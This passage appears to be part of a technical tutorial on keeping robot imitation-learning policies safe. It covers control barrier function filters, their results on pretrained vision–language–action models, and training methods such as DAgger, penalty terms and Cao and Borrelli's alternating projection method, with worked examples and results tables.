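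The reason is that the proof confines the cart to states where $\psi_1 \ge 0$, which here means a speed of at most half the distance per second. The expert's cart leaves this region after about one second. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states that, in general, a high-order barrier guarantees only that the robot stays where the margin and all the functions derived from it are non-negative. Many states outside that region are safe, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

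If a filter with $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 1.2$ runs from the start, the cart never reaches the state in the last column. The filter raises the braking to a peak of about 1.13 m/s², and the cart stops roughly 1.8 m from the wall instead of 0.24 m. At that distance, the cart fails if its task is to unload within half a metre of the wall.

Higher gains remove this conservativeness. With $p_1 = 1.5$ and $p_2 = 3$, the condition never requires more braking than the expert applies. But if a policy doesn't brake, the cart stays at full speed until it is 4 m from the wall, and the condition then requires braking of up to 3 m/s². With the lower gains, it would require only 1.13 m/s² for the same policy. The right gains therefore depend on the brakes as well as on the expert. Some networks learn their gains from demonstrations.

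### Finding the nearest safe action

A safety filter usually solves a quadratic program, which means that it minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - \hat u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_j u \ge c_j \ \text{ for every } j$$

Here $\hat u$ is the policy's action, and each inequality is a barrier condition or a motor limit. If $\hat u$ satisfies them all, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the solution is the projection of $\hat u$ onto the set of safe actions, which is the point in that set closest to $\hat u$.

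With a single condition, no solver is necessary because the answer has a formula:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \hat u + \frac{\max(0,\ c - A\hat u)}{\lVert A \rVert^2}\,A^{\top}$$

For the cart, the filtered action is the larger of the policy's braking rate and the required rate. The safety proof also assumes that the filtered action does not jump as the state changes. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a quadratic program meets that assumption.

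### Checking a backup manoeuvre

A predictive filter checks whether the robot could still save itself after the policy's next action. The designer supplies a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking or a swerve. At each control step, the filter does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to by the next control step.
2. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from that state until the robot is at rest.
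3. If the margin stays at zero or above throughout, the robot executes the policy's action. If not, it starts the backup manoeuvre, or the filter searches for a nearby action that passes the check.

The robot executes an action only after confirming that the backup would work afterwards, so it always has a working backup. This argument assumes that the prediction is accurate and that the robot is safe once it has stopped. A stationary robot isn't safe if an obstacle is moving towards it.

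If the cart can brake at up to 2 m/s², it can stop within $v^2/4$ metres, so the check passes as long as $d \ge v^2/4$. With the earlier policy, which copies the expert but starts braking a tenth of a second late, this filter would not act until the cart was about 11 cm from the wall and still moving at 0.66 m/s. It would then apply the brakes fully. The filter barely restricts the policy, but it intervenes abruptly and leaves almost no room for error.

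Ames and colleagues describe how to turn the same check into a barrier condition. They define the margin as the smallest distance the robot would reach during the backup manoeuvre, which for the cart is $b = d - v^2/4$. The action now appears in the margin's first derivative, and full braking always satisfies the condition. With a gain of 1, the condition never requires more than 0.815 m/s² of braking on the expert's path, just below the expert's 0.82 m/s². The expert's whole stop therefore passes unchanged, within the limits of the brakes.

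Few robots have such a simple formula for the backup, so the filter usually has to simulate the manoeuvre numerically. A quadratic program also needs the gradient of the result. Ames and colleagues warn that this becomes computationally difficult as the number of state variables grows.

### What projection does to imitation error

A filter that projects the policy's action onto the set of safe actions can't increase its squared distance to the expert's action if that set is convex and contains the expert's action. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear inequalities always produce a convex set.

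Let $\hat u$ be the policy's action, $u^*$ the expert's action, and $P$ the safe action closest to $\hat u$. By convexity, every point $P + t(u^* - P)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1 is safe, so none of these points is closer to $\hat u$ than $P$ is:

$$\lVert \hat u - P \rVert^2 \ \le\ \lVert \hat u - P \rVert^2 - 2t\,(\hat u - P)\cdot(u^* - P) + t^2 \lVert u^* - P \rVert^2$$

Cancelling the common term, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $(\hat u - P)\cdot(u^* - P) \le 0$. Expanding the policy's original squared error then gives

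$$\lVert \hat u - u^* \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat u - P \rVert^2 + \lVert P - u^* \rVert^2 - 2(\hat u - P)\cdot(u^* - P) \ \ge\ \lVert \hat u - P \rVert^2 + \lVert P - u^* \rVert^2$$

The squared error thus falls by at least the square of the correction. At the start of the cart's run, with $p_2 = 1.2$, the condition requires braking of 0.80 m/s². Policy A from the braking example brakes at 0.79, so the filter raises its braking to 0.80, and the squared error drops from 0.0009 to 0.0004.

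If the assumptions hold at every held-out state, filtering can't raise the imitation error. Each of them can fail.

**The expert is outside the safe set.** Two seconds into the expert's run, the same condition requires 1.83 m/s². A policy that copies the expert perfectly has zero error before filtering and a squared error of about 1.0 afterwards. An expert can be outside the safe set because it is unsafe or, as here, because the gains are more conservative than the expert.

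**The state estimate can be wrong.** If the distance sensor reads 0.3 m too short at the start, the filter requires braking at 0.98 m/s² and overrides a perfect copy of the expert. If the sensor reads 0.3 m too long, the filter requires only 0.62 m/s² and accepts the policy that brakes at 0.79 m/s², even though that policy hits the wall unless a later correction stops it.

**A filter can increase the error if it measures distance differently from the error score.** Suppose an action has two components, the safe set is $u_1 + u_2 \ge 1$, the expert chooses (1, 0) and the policy chooses (0.9, 0). The policy's squared error is 0.010. Ordinary projection moves the policy's action to (0.95, 0.05) and halves the error. If the designer weights squared changes to $u_1$ a hundred times as heavily as those to $u_2$, the filter moves the action to about (0.901, 0.099), and the error nearly doubles to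 0.020. The error can also increase if a filter corrects joint speeds but the engineer scores the motion of the robot's hand.

The theorem also compares actions at one state only, whereas each correction changes which states the robot visits next.

### When the guarantee fails

#### No allowed action

Suppose the cart starts 10 m from the wall at 5 m/s, with brakes limited to 2 m/s². It can stop in 6.25 m. But with $p_1 = 0.5$, the barrier condition requires braking at 2.5 m/s² immediately, whatever the value of $p_2$. The quadratic program therefore has no solution, even though the cart could stop before the wall.

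Setting both gains to 1 solves the problem, because the condition then requires no braking at first and never more than 1.84 m/s². Lower gains are therefore not always safer, since they can require harder braking than the robot can manage. Xiao and Belta likewise adjust the gain functions with weights so that the robot can satisfy the barrier condition within the limits of its motors.

Constraints can also conflict. A robot between two people may be able to satisfy the constraint for either person but not for both. The quadratic program then has no solution, so the designer has to decide in advance what the robot does in that case.

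#### Violations between control steps

A digital controller computes an action and holds it until the next step, so the barrier condition can fail in between. For the slow robot approaching a wall, the fastest allowed speed is $p\,d$. If it keeps that speed for $\Delta t$ seconds, its new distance is

$$d_{\text{next}} = d\,(1 - p\,\Delta t)$$

The robot hits the wall if $p\,\Delta t$ is greater than 1. At 20 steps per second, a gain of 10 lets the robot's distance to the wall halve at each step, while a gain of 25 makes it hit the wall. High gains therefore need a fast control loop. Xiao and colleagues attributed the negative margins in their driving test to such violations.

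A discrete-time barrier condition requires the safety margin $b$ at the next step to be at least a fraction $\beta$ of the current margin, $b(x_{k+1}) \ge \beta\,b(x_k)$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. It doesn't check the motion between steps, so a robot that moves 0.4 m per step can clip the corner of a box even if it is clear of the box at both steps. The designer can allow for this by enlarging the obstacle in the model or checking more often.

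#### Errors in the model

Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022) explain in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* that when a disturbance acts on the robot, the safety guarantee holds only for an enlarged set, where the margin can be somewhat negative.

If the slow robot drifts towards the wall up to $\delta$ metres per second faster than its model predicts, then $\dot b \ge -p\,b - \delta$, and the margin can fall to nearly $-\delta/p$. If $\delta$ is 0.1 m/s, the robot can violate the constraint by up to 20 cm with a gain $p$ of 0.5, and by up to 1 cm with a gain of 10. A higher gain reduces the violation caused by model error, but the control rate limits how high the gain can be.

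Cosner and colleagues make the filter stricter by adding terms to the barrier condition that account for disturbances and for errors in the estimated state. In the example, requiring $\dot b \ge -p\,b + \delta$ in the model would fully offset the drift, but it would also keep the robot further from the wall.

*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the designer learns both the model and the barrier from data, their errors compound. The paper instead proposes learning a function of both the state and the action, whose sign shows whether the action is safe. The filter can then check an action without predicting the next state. The learned function still contains errors, so the designer must tighten the constraint to allow for them.

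### Filters on large pretrained policies

Filters are well suited to pretrained vision–language–action models because retraining these models is expensive and their training data may contain few obstacles. Four recent studies added filters to π0.5, the larger of the two pretrained models in Cowling's experiments, without changing its weights. All four ran their tests on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with obstacles near the target object or in the arm's path, or on versions of it with moving obstacles.

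The policy receives images, but a barrier condition needs positions and shapes. The studies differ mainly in how they get from one to the other:

- Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, who also created SafeLIBERO, use a vision–language model to name the most dangerous obstacle. A detector finds it in the image, and the filter keeps an ellipsoid around the gripper away from an ellipsoid fitted around the obstacle.
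- Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found that a part of π0.5's own attention mechanism shows which object it is reaching for. Their filter treats every other object as an obstacle and updates the positions at each step.
- Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extends the approach of Hu and colleagues to the wrist and forearm, and tracks the obstacle as it moves.
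- Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, build a three-dimensional map of occupied space. They obtain $b$ by solving Poisson's equation, which gives a smooth function that is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. The filter applies a barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and on any object it holds.

The table shows results without and with each filter. "Safe success" means completing the task without a collision. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over their four groups of tasks.

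| Filter | Obstacles | Episodes with a collision | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | Not reported |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 21.4% → 55.8% |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |

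Every filter cut collisions by more than half, and none reduced average task success by more than two percentage points. Success rose in two studies. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle, which then blocks the target. None of the studies reports imitation error, so they don't show how far the filters moved the policy away from its expert.

The tests define collisions differently, so the rows are not a ranking. Agarwal counts any episode in which the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm. When only recorded contact between robot and obstacle is counted, the filter reduced collisions from 53.9% to 13.2%. Wilkinson and colleagues also tested Hu and colleagues' filter under the Wilkinson rules, giving it the name of the correct obstacle. Hu's filter had a collision rate of 27.0%, three times that of Wilkinson's, but a higher success rate, at 68.1%. The two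 filters' safe success rates were about equal.

Evidence from physical robots is limited. Agarwal tested a small arm on four tasks, with 16 runs in each condition. The arm touched the obstacle in 11 runs without the filter and 3 with it, and completed the task in 13 runs without the filter and 11 with it. A difference in contacts that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Wilkinson and colleagues showed their filter working on a Franka arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, but they report no success rates for this demonstration.

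#### Obstacles missing from the filter's data

Some collisions remained, although the proofs would lead one to expect none. Hu and colleagues attribute most of them to perception errors, in which the system picked the wrong obstacle, located it inaccurately or underestimated its size. In other cases, a part of the arm that the filter didn't guard hit something.

Wilkinson and colleagues found that collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3% when a filter left out the object in the gripper. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%.

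A filter can be useless if its data is out of date. In one group of Park and colleagues' tasks with moving obstacles, collisions occurred in 90.0% of episodes without a filter and 90.5% with a filter that located the obstacles only at the start. Updating the positions at every step reduced the collision rate to 30.5%.

Better perception doesn't remove every collision. In Agarwal's test with the longest obstacle movement, the collision rate was 30.3% when the system used only the obstacle's initial position, 22.4% when it tracked the obstacle, and 18.4% when it had the obstacle's exact shape and motion, so the remaining collisions must have other causes. Agarwal lists several gaps between the proof and the working system: the robot holds each command between steps, the filter only approximates how the arm's links move, and the condition doesn't include the obstacle's velocity. If no safe action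 exists, the system executes the policy's original action without protection, whereas Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop.

Filters that learn the constraint from images have a similar problem. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters that follow written safety instructions reduced collisions, but collision rates on the grabbing and wiping tasks remained high when the filter had to infer the obstacles' positions from images.

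#### Corrections that stall the task

A filter computes the smallest change to the current action, even if a larger one would make the task easier later. This can leave the wheeled robot stuck. In the second derivative of its margin, the turn rate is multiplied by $2vw$, where $v$ is the speed and $w$ is the sideways distance from the obstacle's centre to the robot's line of travel. If the robot is heading straight for the centre, $w$ is zero and turning has no effect on the barrier condition. The filter therefore only brakes, and the robot stops in front of an obstacle it could have driven round.

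Pretrained policies also get stuck. On the tasks that vary the target object, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%, although safe success rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. Some attempts failed when the policy kept directing the arm to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. In others, the arm needed a longer detour than the policy had planned. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the share of episodes that avoided the obstacle but didn't complete the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the filter guarded several links.

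Corrections can also take the robot into states that its demonstrations don't cover. Hu and colleagues observed that their filter sometimes lifted the arm higher than was usual in the training data, and the policy then behaved erratically and failed to return to its goal. On the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. They recommend adding training data from the states the filter pushes the robot into. Agarwal suggests giving the policy information about the corrections, because π0.5 plans ten actions at a time in that system and doesn't observe the filter's changes until it plans the next ten.

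## Training on safer data, with penalties and with projected actions

A safety filter has to run for as long as the robot does, and frequent corrections can take the robot far from the behaviour the engineer wanted. Cao and Borrelli therefore use a filter only during training and remove it from the finished controller. Training a policy with a filter isn't enough to make the filter safe to remove, because the constraint applies only to the filtered actions and the policy never has to propose safe ones itself.

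An engineer can change the data, the loss or the training procedure. Changing the data takes the least effort.

### Safer demonstrations

The simplest step is to ask the demonstrator to keep further from obstacles. In the braking example, one expert stops 1.30 m from the wall and another stops 0.24 m from it. A copy of the first doesn't crash despite errors that make a copy of the second crash.

Deleting unsafe demonstrations is also easy, but it can remove the most important recordings. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, consider a driver who exceeds an acceleration limit by braking hard for a pedestrian who has stepped out. They advise keeping such recordings because the recordings show what an expert does in an emergency.

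A third option is to correct the expert with a filter and copy the result. Cao and Borrelli tried this with a simulated car on an L-shaped race track. Their expert was a model predictive controller that drove fast and took risks. In 31 of 120 episodes, it violated the constraint by letting the car stray more than 0.55 m sideways or turn more than 90 degrees from the direction of the track. A predictive filter removed all the violations and raised the expert's average lap time by about 1%, from 5.171 to 5.219 seconds.

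Policies that copied the unfiltered expert violated the constraint in 55 of 360 episodes (15.3%), with a lap time of 5.144 seconds. Policies that copied the filtered expert, which had no violations, still violated the constraint in 24 of 360 episodes (6.7%), with a lap time of 5.189 seconds.

One reason is that a filter making the smallest possible change to an unsafe action moves it only to the edge of the safe set, where even a small copying error can cause a violation.

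### The least that safety can cost in imitation error

Filtering the expert also shows how much imitation error a safe policy must accept. Let $u_i$ be the expert's action at training state $x_i$, and let $\Pi_i(u_i)$ be the safe action closest to it. No safe action at that state is closer to the expert's, so every policy that is safe on all $N$ training states has

$$\text{MSE} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert u_i - \Pi_i(u_i)\rVert^2$$

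The right-hand side is the mean squared distance from the expert's actions to the safe set. A policy reaches this minimum by outputting the corrected expert action at every training state.

Suppose the expert chooses an action of 1 at one state in twenty, where the limit is 0.8, and acts safely at all other states. The minimum imitation error is then $0.05 \times 0.2^2 = 0.002$. If the expert is safe everywhere, the minimum is zero and safety adds no imitation error, provided that the network can represent the expert's actions. If the network can't represent the corrected actions, its minimum is higher.

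"Safe" here means inside the safe set the engineer chose. That set can exclude harmless actions, as the barrier condition with low gains did for the braking expert. An engineer who finds a large minimum should therefore check whether the expert is reckless or the constraint is too conservative.

The minimum is easy to compute before training, because it needs only the recordings and a filter. It doesn't measure the loss in task performance, which can be much smaller or larger. The racing expert needed the filter to stay on the track in a quarter of its episodes, but lost only 0.048 seconds per lap.

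### Expert labels on states the policy reaches

Corrected demonstrations still cover only the states that the expert visits. Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, adds the states that the policy visits. Ross and colleagues introduced it as a loop:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy control the robot and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
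4. Add these pairs to the dataset, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also take some of the actions during step 2, which helps in early rounds, when a poor policy might spend time in states that a better one will never reach. But Ross and colleagues found that giving the policy full control after the first round often works best.

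In the braking example, DAgger would add the unfamiliar states in which policy A's cart nears the wall too fast to the training data. The labels for these states are useful if the expert calculates how hard to brake from the distance and speed. If the expert always brakes at 0.82 m/s², following its label would send the cart into the wall.

The theory also depends on an expert that can recover from any single wrong action at a small extra cost $u$. Ross and colleagues proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ for runs of $T$ steps, at least one of the policies has a total extra cost within a bound of the form $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could reach on all the states collected. If the expert recovers within a few steps, $u$ stays small, but in the worst case it grows with $T$ and the advantage over plain cloning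 disappears. This can happen with collisions. A cart moving at 4 m/s, 3 m from a wall, has to brake at 2.7 m/s² to stop in time, and if its brakes manage only 2 m/s², even a perfect label can't prevent the crash. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't generally have.

#### When the expert is a person

An algorithm can easily label thousands of states, but a person struggles to steer a robot that keeps taking back control. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that constant switching makes the system oscillate, so the expert finds it hard to give useful corrections. The paper describes human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) as a method in which the person decides when to take over, stepping in when the robot enters an unsafe state and handing back control once the robot is safe again.

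Developers of large robot models also use this version. *DeMaVLA* (2026) presents a vision–language–action model that folds clothes with two arms. Its developers ran the model on real robots, recorded people's corrections when it failed, and trained it further on those corrections.

*I3L* (2026) compares corrections with ordinary demonstrations for robots that move around and handle objects. Across eight tasks, 100 additional demonstrations raised the success rate by an average of 32.7 percentage points. The same number of corrections, collected over four rounds of HG-DAgger, raised it by 68.3 points. These figures measure task success, not how many safety violations the corrections prevented.

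DAgger has two weaknesses as a safety method. First, the policy has to control the robot while it still performs poorly, so someone must intervene when it makes mistakes, or the data must be collected in simulation. Second, the labels are only as safe as the expert. The racing policies that violated the constraint in 15.3% of episodes had trained on DAgger data, so labeling the states the policy visits did not make up for a risky expert and a loss that ignores the constraint.

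### Penalty training

Penalty training puts the constraint into the loss. Take a single state where the expert's action is 1 and the limit is 0.8. With a squared penalty of weight $\lambda$, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u - 1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\max(0,\ u - 0.8)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(u - 1) + \lambda(u - 0.8) = 0$, and so

$$u = \frac{1 + 0.8\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

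| Weight $\lambda$ | Best action | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 99 | 0.802 | 0.002 |

The violation is $0.2/(1 + \lambda)$, which is positive for every finite weight $\lambda$. At the limit, the squared penalty has a slope of zero, while the imitation loss still falls towards the expert's action at a rate of 0.2. Moving slightly past the limit therefore always lowers the total loss. Cao and Borrelli prove more generally that if the best safe actions lie on the edge of the safe set and the imitation loss could fall further outside it, no finite weight makes those actions the optimum of the penalised loss. Wherever the penalised training settles, the distance to the safe set equals the slope of the imitation loss divided by $\lambda$.

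A very large weight makes the violation at the optimum negligible but makes the optimum harder to reach by training. With a step size of $\eta$, each gradient step in the example multiplies the distance from the optimum by $1 - \eta(1 + \lambda)$. The steps diverge if $\eta$ is greater than $2/(1 + \lambda)$, which is 1 for a weight of 1 but 0.02 for a weight of 99. A step small enough to prevent divergence under a large penalty makes slow progress on imitation.

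The engineer can avoid the bias in two simple ways. The first is to tighten the limit during training. With a weight of 9, a training limit of 0.778 puts the optimum at 0.8, but it also penalises a safe expert action of 0.79. The second is to penalise the size of the violation instead of its square. The slope of that penalty doesn't fall to zero at the limit, so in the example any weight above 0.2 puts the optimum at exactly 0.8. But the slope changes abruptly at the limit, so gradient steps of a fixed size tend to move back and forth across it.

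A network also uses the same weights for every state, so correcting the action at one state changes the actions at others. Training may therefore leave violations at a few states if that improves the fit at the many states where the constraint plays no role.

### Weights that adapt during training

Primal–dual methods adjust the pressure from the constraint automatically. They alternate between training the policy and raising a weight for as long as violations remain. The augmented Lagrangian method keeps the squared penalty at a fixed weight $\gamma$ and adds a second term, $\mu(u - 0.8)$, whose multiplier $\mu$ starts at zero. After each round of training, $\mu$ grows by $\gamma$ times the remaining violation. In the example, with $\gamma = 9$:

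| Round | Multiplier $\mu$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.802 |
| 3 | 0.198 | 0.8002 |

The violation shrinks tenfold each round even though the penalty weight stays fixed. The multiplier approaches 0.2, the slope of the imitation loss at the limit, and the two then cancel. This calculation assumes each round finds the exact optimum, but training a network finds it only approximately.

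The multiplier can't settle if the constraints conflict. A car at 10 m/s with a pedestrian 10 m ahead must brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time, which is impossible under an acceleration limit of 3 m/s². Andrews and colleagues argue that such conflicts are common in imitation learning and make training unstable. They prioritize the constraints by letting the penalty weight of the less important one shrink relative to the other. For convex problems, they prove that training then satisfies the important constraint, breaks the other as little as possible, and imitates the expert as well as it can within those bounds.

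The test used a simulated car that meets pedestrians on a crossing. The noisy expert hit the pedestrian in 18% of runs. A policy trained to give pedestrian safety and the acceleration limit equal priority did so in 14%, and one trained to put pedestrian safety first did so in 0%. An acceleration limit can seem like a safety measure, but a policy trained only to respect it collided in 31% of runs, more often than its expert, because it couldn't brake hard enough.

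### Alternating imitation steps with safety steps

Cao and Borrelli avoid adding the two losses together. Their training loop does the following:

1. It takes one ordinary gradient step that brings the network's actions closer to the expert's.
2. It runs the network's current action at each training state through a safety filter, which returns the nearest safe action.
3. It takes $K$ gradient steps that bring the network's actions closer to these safe ones. In the better version, it recomputes the safe actions before every step.
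4. It returns to step 1, with $K$ growing slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The network operates alone at run time. In the example with a limit of 0.8, suppose the network's action starts a round at the limit and the imitation step raises it to 0.82. If each safety step halves the excess, three steps bring the action down to 0.8025 and eight bring it to 0.8001. More safety steps reduce the violation without a larger penalty weight or a smaller imitation step.

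The loop approximates projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. An exact version would have to find the nearest network weights that produce safe actions. This is hard because such weights generally form a non-convex set, even if the safe actions at each state form a convex one.

Recomputing the safe actions at every step matters because a network may be unable to output a given list of targets exactly. If the targets are fixed, the network can then stay outside the safe set however many steps it takes, and copying a filtered expert has the same weakness. Recomputing the targets means the network only needs to be able to move towards the safe set, which it can enter at any point.

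Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the network's actions on the training states approach the safe set. Their distance from the best safe actions is eventually at most

$$\frac{r}{1 - r}\, d$$

Here $d^2$ is the minimum imitation error from the earlier inequality, so $d$ is zero if the expert is safe. The number $r$ measures how far the gradient steps push the network's actions off the intended direction, and must be less than 1. For $r = 0.2$, the bound is a quarter of $d$.

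#### The double integrator

The first test has a known answer and uses a double integrator, an object on a line whose controller sets its acceleration, much like the cart. Its position and speed must stay between −15 and 15, and its acceleration between −1 and 1. A network outputs the next 20 accelerations, and the controller applies the first. The object should come to rest at position 14, which is also the tightened limit that Cao and Borrelli used in training.

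The "expert" in this test is the best plan without any constraints, which is unsafe at about 70% of the 2,000 training states. Cao and Borrelli could also compute the best safe plan, which the network never saw, and measure how close each method came to it. The results are averages over three random seeds:

| Method | Gradient steps | Distance from best safe plan | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
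| No safety term | 12,000 | 4.24 | 58% |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 4,000 | 0.39 | 49% |
| Penalty, weight 30 | 4,000 | 0.16 | 24% |
| Penalty, weight 100 | 4,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Penalty, weight 300 | 4,000 | 0.13 | 2% |
| Penalty, weight 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.19 | 1% |
| Alternating, fewest safety steps | 1,200 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Alternating, twice as many | 2,000 | 0.15 | 1% |
| Alternating, four times as many | 3,800 | 0.14 | 0% |

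As the theory predicts, increasing the penalty weight reduced violations, but beyond a weight of 100 the plans moved away from the best safe plan again because training slowed. The alternating method was safe or nearly safe at every setting and needed fewer steps.

The network trained with a penalty weight of 100 came closest to the best safe plan, with an average distance of 0.11, but it broke the limits in a tenth of its episodes. The alternating network with the fewest safety steps had an average distance of 0.18 and never broke the limits. The controller with the smaller average distance from the target therefore isn't necessarily the safer one, even when the target is safe.

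The advantage depends on how many states need correcting. In a variant where the network output a single action and only 1.5% of states needed correcting, the alternating method stalled. More than 93% of the change from each block of safety steps then fell on states that were already safe.

#### The race track

Races are closer to that sparse case. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 units and received the car's full state. Cao and Borrelli trained them for 300 passes with DAgger and reduced the expert's weight in choosing the actions by 1% per pass. For each small batch of data, the alternating method took one safety step at first and eight by the end, and each step ran the filter on 16 states.

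The predictive filter tries 57 actions around the proposed one and simulates 15 steps for each. Its backup manoeuvre is to brake and steer back to the centreline. In the tests without a filter, each network drove from 120 starting positions for up to 12 laps. Lap times include only laps completed before the first violation.

| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
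| Plain cloning | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 (its best) | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 s |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 149 of 720 (20.7%) | 5.209 s |
| Penalty, weight 10, as many filter calls as alternating | 41 of 720 (5.7%) | 5.192 s |
| Primal–dual, final weight about 4.4 | 56 of 360 (15.6%) | 5.201 s |
| Primal–dual, final weight about 19 | 46 of 360 (12.8%) | 5.178 s |
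| Alternating, one safety step | 84 of 720 (11.7%) | 5.142 s |
| Alternating, up to eight steps, fixed targets | 44 of 720 (6.1%) | 5.142 s |
| Alternating, up to eight steps, new targets each step | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

The full alternating method had about a sixth of the violation rate of the best penalty weight, and its lap times were as fast as plain cloning's. Cao and Borrelli don't report imitation error for the race, so it is unknown whether the method made imitation less accurate.

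The primal–dual runs did no better than the runs with fixed weights. This primal–dual variant raises the weight on the squared violation but adds no separate multiplier, so the bias of a finite penalty remains. Cao and Borrelli also tried shrinking the step size, as the theory for large penalties requires. The networks trained this way never learned to drive properly and violated the constraint in 271 of 360 episodes.

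#### Differences between seeds

The number of violating episodes varied a lot between networks trained in the same way from different random seeds. With a penalty weight of 10, six seeds had 8, 25, 12, 73, 18 and 13 violating episodes out of 120, so an engineer who trained only one network could have seen a violation rate anywhere from 7% to 61%. With the alternating method at the same weight, the same seeds had 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 and 2.

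Cao and Borrelli added the last three seeds after an initial comparison of weights. If they list the seeds in order, the first three had no violations and the added three had 7 in 360 episodes, or 1.9%. The 1.9% is probably the fairer estimate, since the first three seeds' results may have influenced which weight they tested further. It is still well below the 5.8% with the penalty.

The alternating method also has a weight, which sets the size of its safety steps. At weights of 10 and 100, it violated the constraint in 13 of 1,080 episodes. At weights of 1 and below, it did so in 137 of 1,080, compared with 98 for the penalty at the same weights, because the safety steps were too small to finish the correction within the training time. The engineer therefore has to make the weight large enough, but a further tenfold increase did no harm in these tests.

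The two methods did not use the same optimisers throughout, which could explain some of the gap between them. The penalty runs used Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps automatically, for the combined loss. The alternating runs used Adam for imitation and plain gradient steps for safety.

#### Where the gain comes from

As Cao and Borrelli state, the conditions of the proof do not hold in the race. The filter changed the action at only 6 to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps, and 88 to 95% of each block's effect fell on states that needed no correction. The steps pointed about 70 degrees or more away from the intended direction. The set of actions the filter accepts is also not convex.

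To find out why the method worked anyway, they took the final DAgger dataset from an alternating run with seven safety steps per batch and trained new networks on it from scratch by plain cloning, with no safety term. These networks violated the constraint in 13 of 360 episodes, close to the 9 of 360 for the alternating networks. New networks trained on the dataset from a plain cloning run violated it in 110 of 360.

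Most of the gain therefore comes from the data. The safety steps are largest early in training, when they influence which states the policy visits and the expert labels. The expert's actions in those states are safer to copy. The evidence is limited, because 110 violations is twice the 55 of the original cloned policies, so retraining itself adds variation, and because Cao and Borrelli didn't retrain on the datasets from the penalty runs.

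If this explanation is right, an engineer with a fixed set of recordings shouldn't expect the same improvement on a task where few states need correcting. A real car also couldn't easily gather such data, because until about the 90th pass, nearly every unfiltered test episode ended in a violation, whatever the training method. Cao and Borrelli consider a run-time filter a sensible fallback because their guarantees cover only the training states.

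### Constraints that nobody has written down

All methods that use a penalty or a projection need a formula or program that distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones. Some rules are hard to express that way, such as how much room to leave a nervous pedestrian. Several methods from 2026 infer the constraint from examples instead.

#### From bad examples

In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) assume they have a large set of successful recordings of mixed safety and a small set known to be unsafe, such as drives through red lights. They train a cost model to give the unsafe recordings a higher total cost than the mixed ones. A second network predicts the long-run cost of each action, and the policy trains on an imitation loss plus a weighted penalty for this predicted cost. The weight rises when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than those in the recordings and falls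 when they have a lower one.

Across six simulated tasks, the method produced policies nearly 2.8 times safer than those of its best competitor. It can't learn to avoid a kind of bad behaviour that is missing from the examples, so it is better suited to common, recognisable violations than to rare accidents.

#### From good examples

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, which starts from 40 safe human demonstrations per task. SafeQIL trains a classifier to recognise states like those in the demonstrations. It then lowers the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar states, so that the policy tends to return to familiar ones. It also needs a task reward and trial-and-error practice, so it is not pure imitation.

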